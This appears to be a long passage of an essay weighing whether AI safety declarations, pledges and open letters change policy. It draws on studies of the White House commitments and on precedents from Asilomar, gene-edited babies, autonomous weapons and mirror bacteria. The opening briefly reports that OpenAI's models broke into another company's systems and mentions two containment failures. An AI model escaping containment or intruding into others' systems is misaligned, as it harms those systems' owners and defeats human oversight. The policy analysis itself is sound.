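Pachocki signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines about a year before he wrote either essay. He had supported binding international limits well before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so his proposals were not only an attempt to limit the damage from that incident.

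Pachocki's signature is much weaker evidence that the campaign influenced him. People usually sign statements they already agree with, and as OpenAI's chief scientist he could learn what advanced models might do without a petition. In his November essay, he argues from OpenAI's own results, especially the sudden run of mathematical discoveries. He also asks developers for a limit that they could cross once monitoring improved, whereas the campaign asked governments for prohibitions that hold under all circumstances. His September essay, which called for international coordination and mandatory safety requirements, is closer to what he had signed.

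A change at OpenAI soon after September 2025 would have been better evidence of the call's influence. Altman did not sign it, and OpenAI proposed shared limits fourteen months later, after two of its own containment failures. The campaign may have made it easier for Pachocki to say such things in public, but the failures gave OpenAI a much more pressing reason to let him.

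## Evidence that declarations change policy or conduct

The uncertainty about what moved Pachocki applies to most declarations about AI. The same alarming events that lead scientists to publish warnings also lead governments and companies to act, so a policy can follow a warning without being caused by it.

### Influence or coincidence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) relies mainly on the order of events, from the open letters of 2023 to the Bletchley summit and then to the government safety institutes. It concludes that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is "a concrete driver of state policy". That may be true, but ChatGPT came out almost four months before the first letter and would have put AI on most governments' agendas anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument against the claim that talk of extinction produced the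 investment boom. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and fears of extinction grew afterwards.

Timing is more useful for ruling out influence than for proving it, as with the Global Call and California's SB 53. Evidence of influence is better if decision-makers cited the declaration at the time, although officials also like to quote famous scientists in support of plans they already had. A visible route of influence is more convincing still. If scientists ask an agency for something specific that it has the power to grant, and it soon does so, coincidence is much less likely.

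Nobody can observe what would have happened without the declaration. Researchers can test a warning by showing it to some people and not to others, but they cannot run that kind of experiment on a summit. To explain a real decision, they can only look for other causes and ask whether those would have been enough to produce it.

Incidents are usually the strongest rival explanation for changes in policy or conduct. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. But searches measure public curiosity, and officials can act without it. European negotiators settled their compute threshold in December 2023, when hardly anyone was searching for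 the term.

Commercial pressure is the other main alternative explanation, and it can lead companies to keep or break their pledges. A company may publish safety tests because business customers want to see them, in which case it would be wrong to credit its pledge to publish. It may also drop a costly promise because its competitors never made one.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

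The most thorough check on whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight pledges to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks. Because the government could regulate the companies, one would expect better compliance than with an open letter.

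Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had had only five months to act on its pledges.

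| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the pledge names | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

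This pattern fits commercial pressure at least as well as it fits the pledges. Every company describes what its models can do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. Far fewer companies showed evidence of keeping promises that customers would never notice.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they generated neither. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse material impossible to detect. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the wording was too vague to support a stricter test. Stelling and colleagues also found the wording of the later safety frameworks too vague for a strict test.

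The study measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters, but this does not prove neglect, because some of them may have disclosed nothing for good security reasons. The paper gives the average score for this pledge as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores it reports imply the lower figure.

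Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show whether the pledges influenced the companies, because there is no matching record of what they did before they signed. OpenAI, for instance, had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so the pledge cannot have started that practice. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that followed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business better. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did about each part of it and what they would have done anyway. Such reports would take little effort, and without them nobody can tell from the most detailed study in the field whether the pledges changed anything.

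### What a warning does to its readers

Researchers can test a warning's effect on opinion much more rigorously. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

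The existential headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The one sign of distraction from present harms came in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it.

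This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers can worry about only one thing at a time. It is less relevant to the 2023 complaint by Gebru and other critics, which concerned institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article reports results only for beliefs about AI's effects.

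Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. The team was looking for a message that would mobilise the public, so it had no obvious reason to understate the effect of any of them. Its result is compatible with that of Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can persuade people that AI might end the world without making them want to do something about it.

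*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more. This is a correlation, so raising someone's sense of risk might not raise their support for rules. Public support is also not enough to change what developers do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling from 2023 in which about 60% of respondents backed the six-month pause, but no leading company paused because of it.

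Signatures may matter less than organisers assume. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed made them more supportive of AI research. The effect was indirect and depended on people coming to believe that the agreement was real. The messages were about beneficial AI, so warnings may not work the same way. Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests* reports a study of more than 2,800 American adults in which scientists' participation in a protest against offshore drilling neither changed support for the protest nor harmed the scientists' credibility.

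Legislators are the more important audience, and one good experiment has tested how they respond. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and some only described the organisation. Relative to the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that either works better.

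Expertise can therefore get a politician's office to open a link or sign up for a webinar, which is what the study measured. It is unknown whether anyone voted differently. The experiment dates from late 2021, according to The Living Library, before ChatGPT led many more people to send those offices their opinions about AI.

### Asilomar and the power of the purse

The best case for declarations comes from biology. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Worried that a modified microbe might infect people, they asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write safety guidelines.

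The NIH set up a committee on recombinant DNA research in October 1974. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and recommended that most of the research go ahead with safeguards matched to its possible hazards, but that the most dangerous experiments wait. The NIH committee first met immediately afterwards and recommended using the Asilomar rules until it had written its own. The NIH issued its own rules in June 1976, based largely on the Asilomar discussions, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

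The evidence of influence in this case is about as strong as such evidence can be. The scientists made a specific request to an agency that could grant it. The agency did so within three months, and its committee explicitly adopted their recommendations. No accident had forced the agency to act. The scientists also controlled much of the research, since the committee behind the letter included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique.

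The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that every institution with NIH funding had to comply, and still does. Private companies had no such obligation but have complied voluntarily. Congress never imposed federal regulation on the technique.

Cities filled part of that gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 while a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders considered the danger. The board called for stricter rules than the NIH guidelines. Scheffler writes that by 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, mostly in response to commercial work, which soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. The rules had some effect on how companies behaved. When a technician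 at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982, the company's president took water samples from the sewers.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NIH. The leading developers fund their own research with money from investors and customers, so they are far more like Biogen than a university laboratory in 1975.

### Gene-edited babies

The next famous declaration had no such funder behind it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, which the American, British and Chinese academies had convened, wrote that it was irresponsible for now to edit genes in a way that children would inherit. Their two main conditions for clinical use were that researchers resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness and that society broadly agree. The Future of Life Institute set almost the same conditions for superintelligence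 ten years later.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The editing technique was cheap and widely known by then, so the summit's organisers could not control who used it. They also could not cut off his funding or close his laboratory. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he had done, but the penalties were unclear.

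States could enforce the limit when they chose to. In December 2015, the US Congress used a spending bill to stop the country's drug regulator from considering such trials. After the announcement, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal code. The incident explains the new offence better than the statement made three years before it.

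The statement was of some use because it gave other scientists a recognised standard to condemn him by, and they did so within days. Few people seem to have followed his example. But other scientists also knew that he had gone to prison and that the technique was still unsafe, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint was due to the summit.

### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Such weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The signatories could refuse to build the weapons, but armed forces and arms manufacturers controlled the development, and only the states that wanted the weapons could enforce a ban.

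Governments had begun discussing the subject at the UN the year before, so the letter did not start the talks, nor has it brought them to a conclusion. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November, after a night of negotiations in Geneva, the members gave a group of experts another two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

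The UN talks in Geneva failed to produce a ban despite wide support. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty at the talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which all have large arms industries, opposed binding commitments, and any one of them could block a proposal (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

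The talks have made some progress. Before the conference, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on their legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the new mandate a "significant achievement", a fair description by the standards of these talks. But more than eleven years after the letter, governments still have not agreed that any rules they write will be legally binding.

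### Mirror life

The most recent of these warnings concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things consistently use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread without limit.

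Scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and urged funders not to support attempts to do so, as UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reported. They said work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, could continue.

Mirror life is closer to Asilomar than to the other two cases. Several of the signatories had a long-term goal of creating mirror organisms until their analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that success was at least a decade away and would require large investments, so a fairly small number of funders could prevent it for now by not funding it.

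Specialists and officials have responded quickly to the warning about mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, sets out a strategy for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating it. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning the same year, and experts met in Singapore in September to discuss it (KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*). RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents have begun to mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions. None of these steps is a ban, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to only monitor.

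Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but nobody was able to, so two years of compliance prove very little. A real test will come when a laboratory gets close and has a reason to continue. The scientists who gave up their own goal of making one are better evidence of changed conduct, but the analysis persuaded them before they wrote the declaration. The danger remains uncertain, since British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

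### The case for slow influence

Defenders of declarations often reply that a declaration first changes what respectable people are willing to do, and that formal rules come later. They therefore consider laws and contracts the wrong place to look for early effects.

Recombinant DNA provides better evidence that declarations change policy or conduct than anything in AI does. Companies followed guidelines that did not bind them. The NIH committee that Berg's letter had asked for also continued after the original worry had subsided. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how, in 1983, when laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, the committee took up the transfer of genes into human patients. A working group then proposed that the committee review the first trials. Because scientists had asked for an institution as well as a pause, a committee already existed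 to deal with a danger that the letter had not been about.

Imperiale and Casadevall also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 188 member states and no means of verification. They credit it with creating limits that have kept people safe. In fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. However, the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The norm against using these weapons may have held even though the ban on making them failed. Generals also have reason to avoid using biological weapons regardless of any norm, because the weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side.

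The argument also needs a time limit, because otherwise its supporters can describe any failure as a delayed success. Berg's letter led to funding rules in under two years. The campaign against autonomous weapons began before 2018 and still hasn't achieved its aim. AI developers move faster than either of these efforts, so a norm that took a decade to form would arrive after many generations of models.

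### The case that declarations replace action

Some critics think declarations do harm because a public promise relieves the pressure for regulation. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates the leading developers' voluntary commitments "failing" on four and "strained" on two, while the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical AI are strained on only one. Its main complaints are that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that when one lowers its standards, competition pushes the others to follow. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits that description quite well.

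These ratings show that voluntary commitments are weak. They do not show that the commitments replace regulation, since they include no case in which officials dropped a planned rule because a declaration had satisfied them.

Critics of Asilomar argue that the declaration mainly served to mark out what remained allowed. By the time the scientists met, they were mostly asking how recombinant DNA research should proceed, not whether it should. They sorted experiments into levels of containment, which kept the decisions in the hands of molecular biologists. Some of them had money at stake. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were seeking a patent on the technique that later brought in about $255 million, and one person who knew about it kept quiet for fear of wrecking the meeting, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards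 at Asilomar* (2025). Anyone who hoped to profit had a reason to want rules, good or bad, so that the moratorium would end.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how American and European scientific bodies then worked together to relax the rules, and how the NIH's revision of December 1978 shifted the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. *Scientific slop* concludes that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade under competitive pressure, and that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively".

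The critics' verdict is too harsh. Imperiale and Casadevall write that the original fears appear to have been greatly overstated, and a conditional limit is supposed to relax when the evidence improves. But the critics are right about who benefited. Scheffler finds that biotechnology companies around Boston came to prefer towns with rules on recombinant DNA, because a company that had met a written standard could build a factory without fearing a sudden ban. The limit had become a kind of permit, which is good for everyone if the work is safe but makes the work harder to stop if it isn't.

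OpenAI's Critical threshold worked as a permit for Astra. A developer that has met its own published condition can present a release as responsible, and critics then have to argue about the safeguards rather than the release itself.

The White House pledges did not prevent a rule, which complicates the claim that weak promises displace strong rules. In October 2023, President Biden followed the pledges with an executive order that required developers to share safety test results. His successor revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody formally withdrew the pledges, so the companies' voluntary promises outlasted the requirement.
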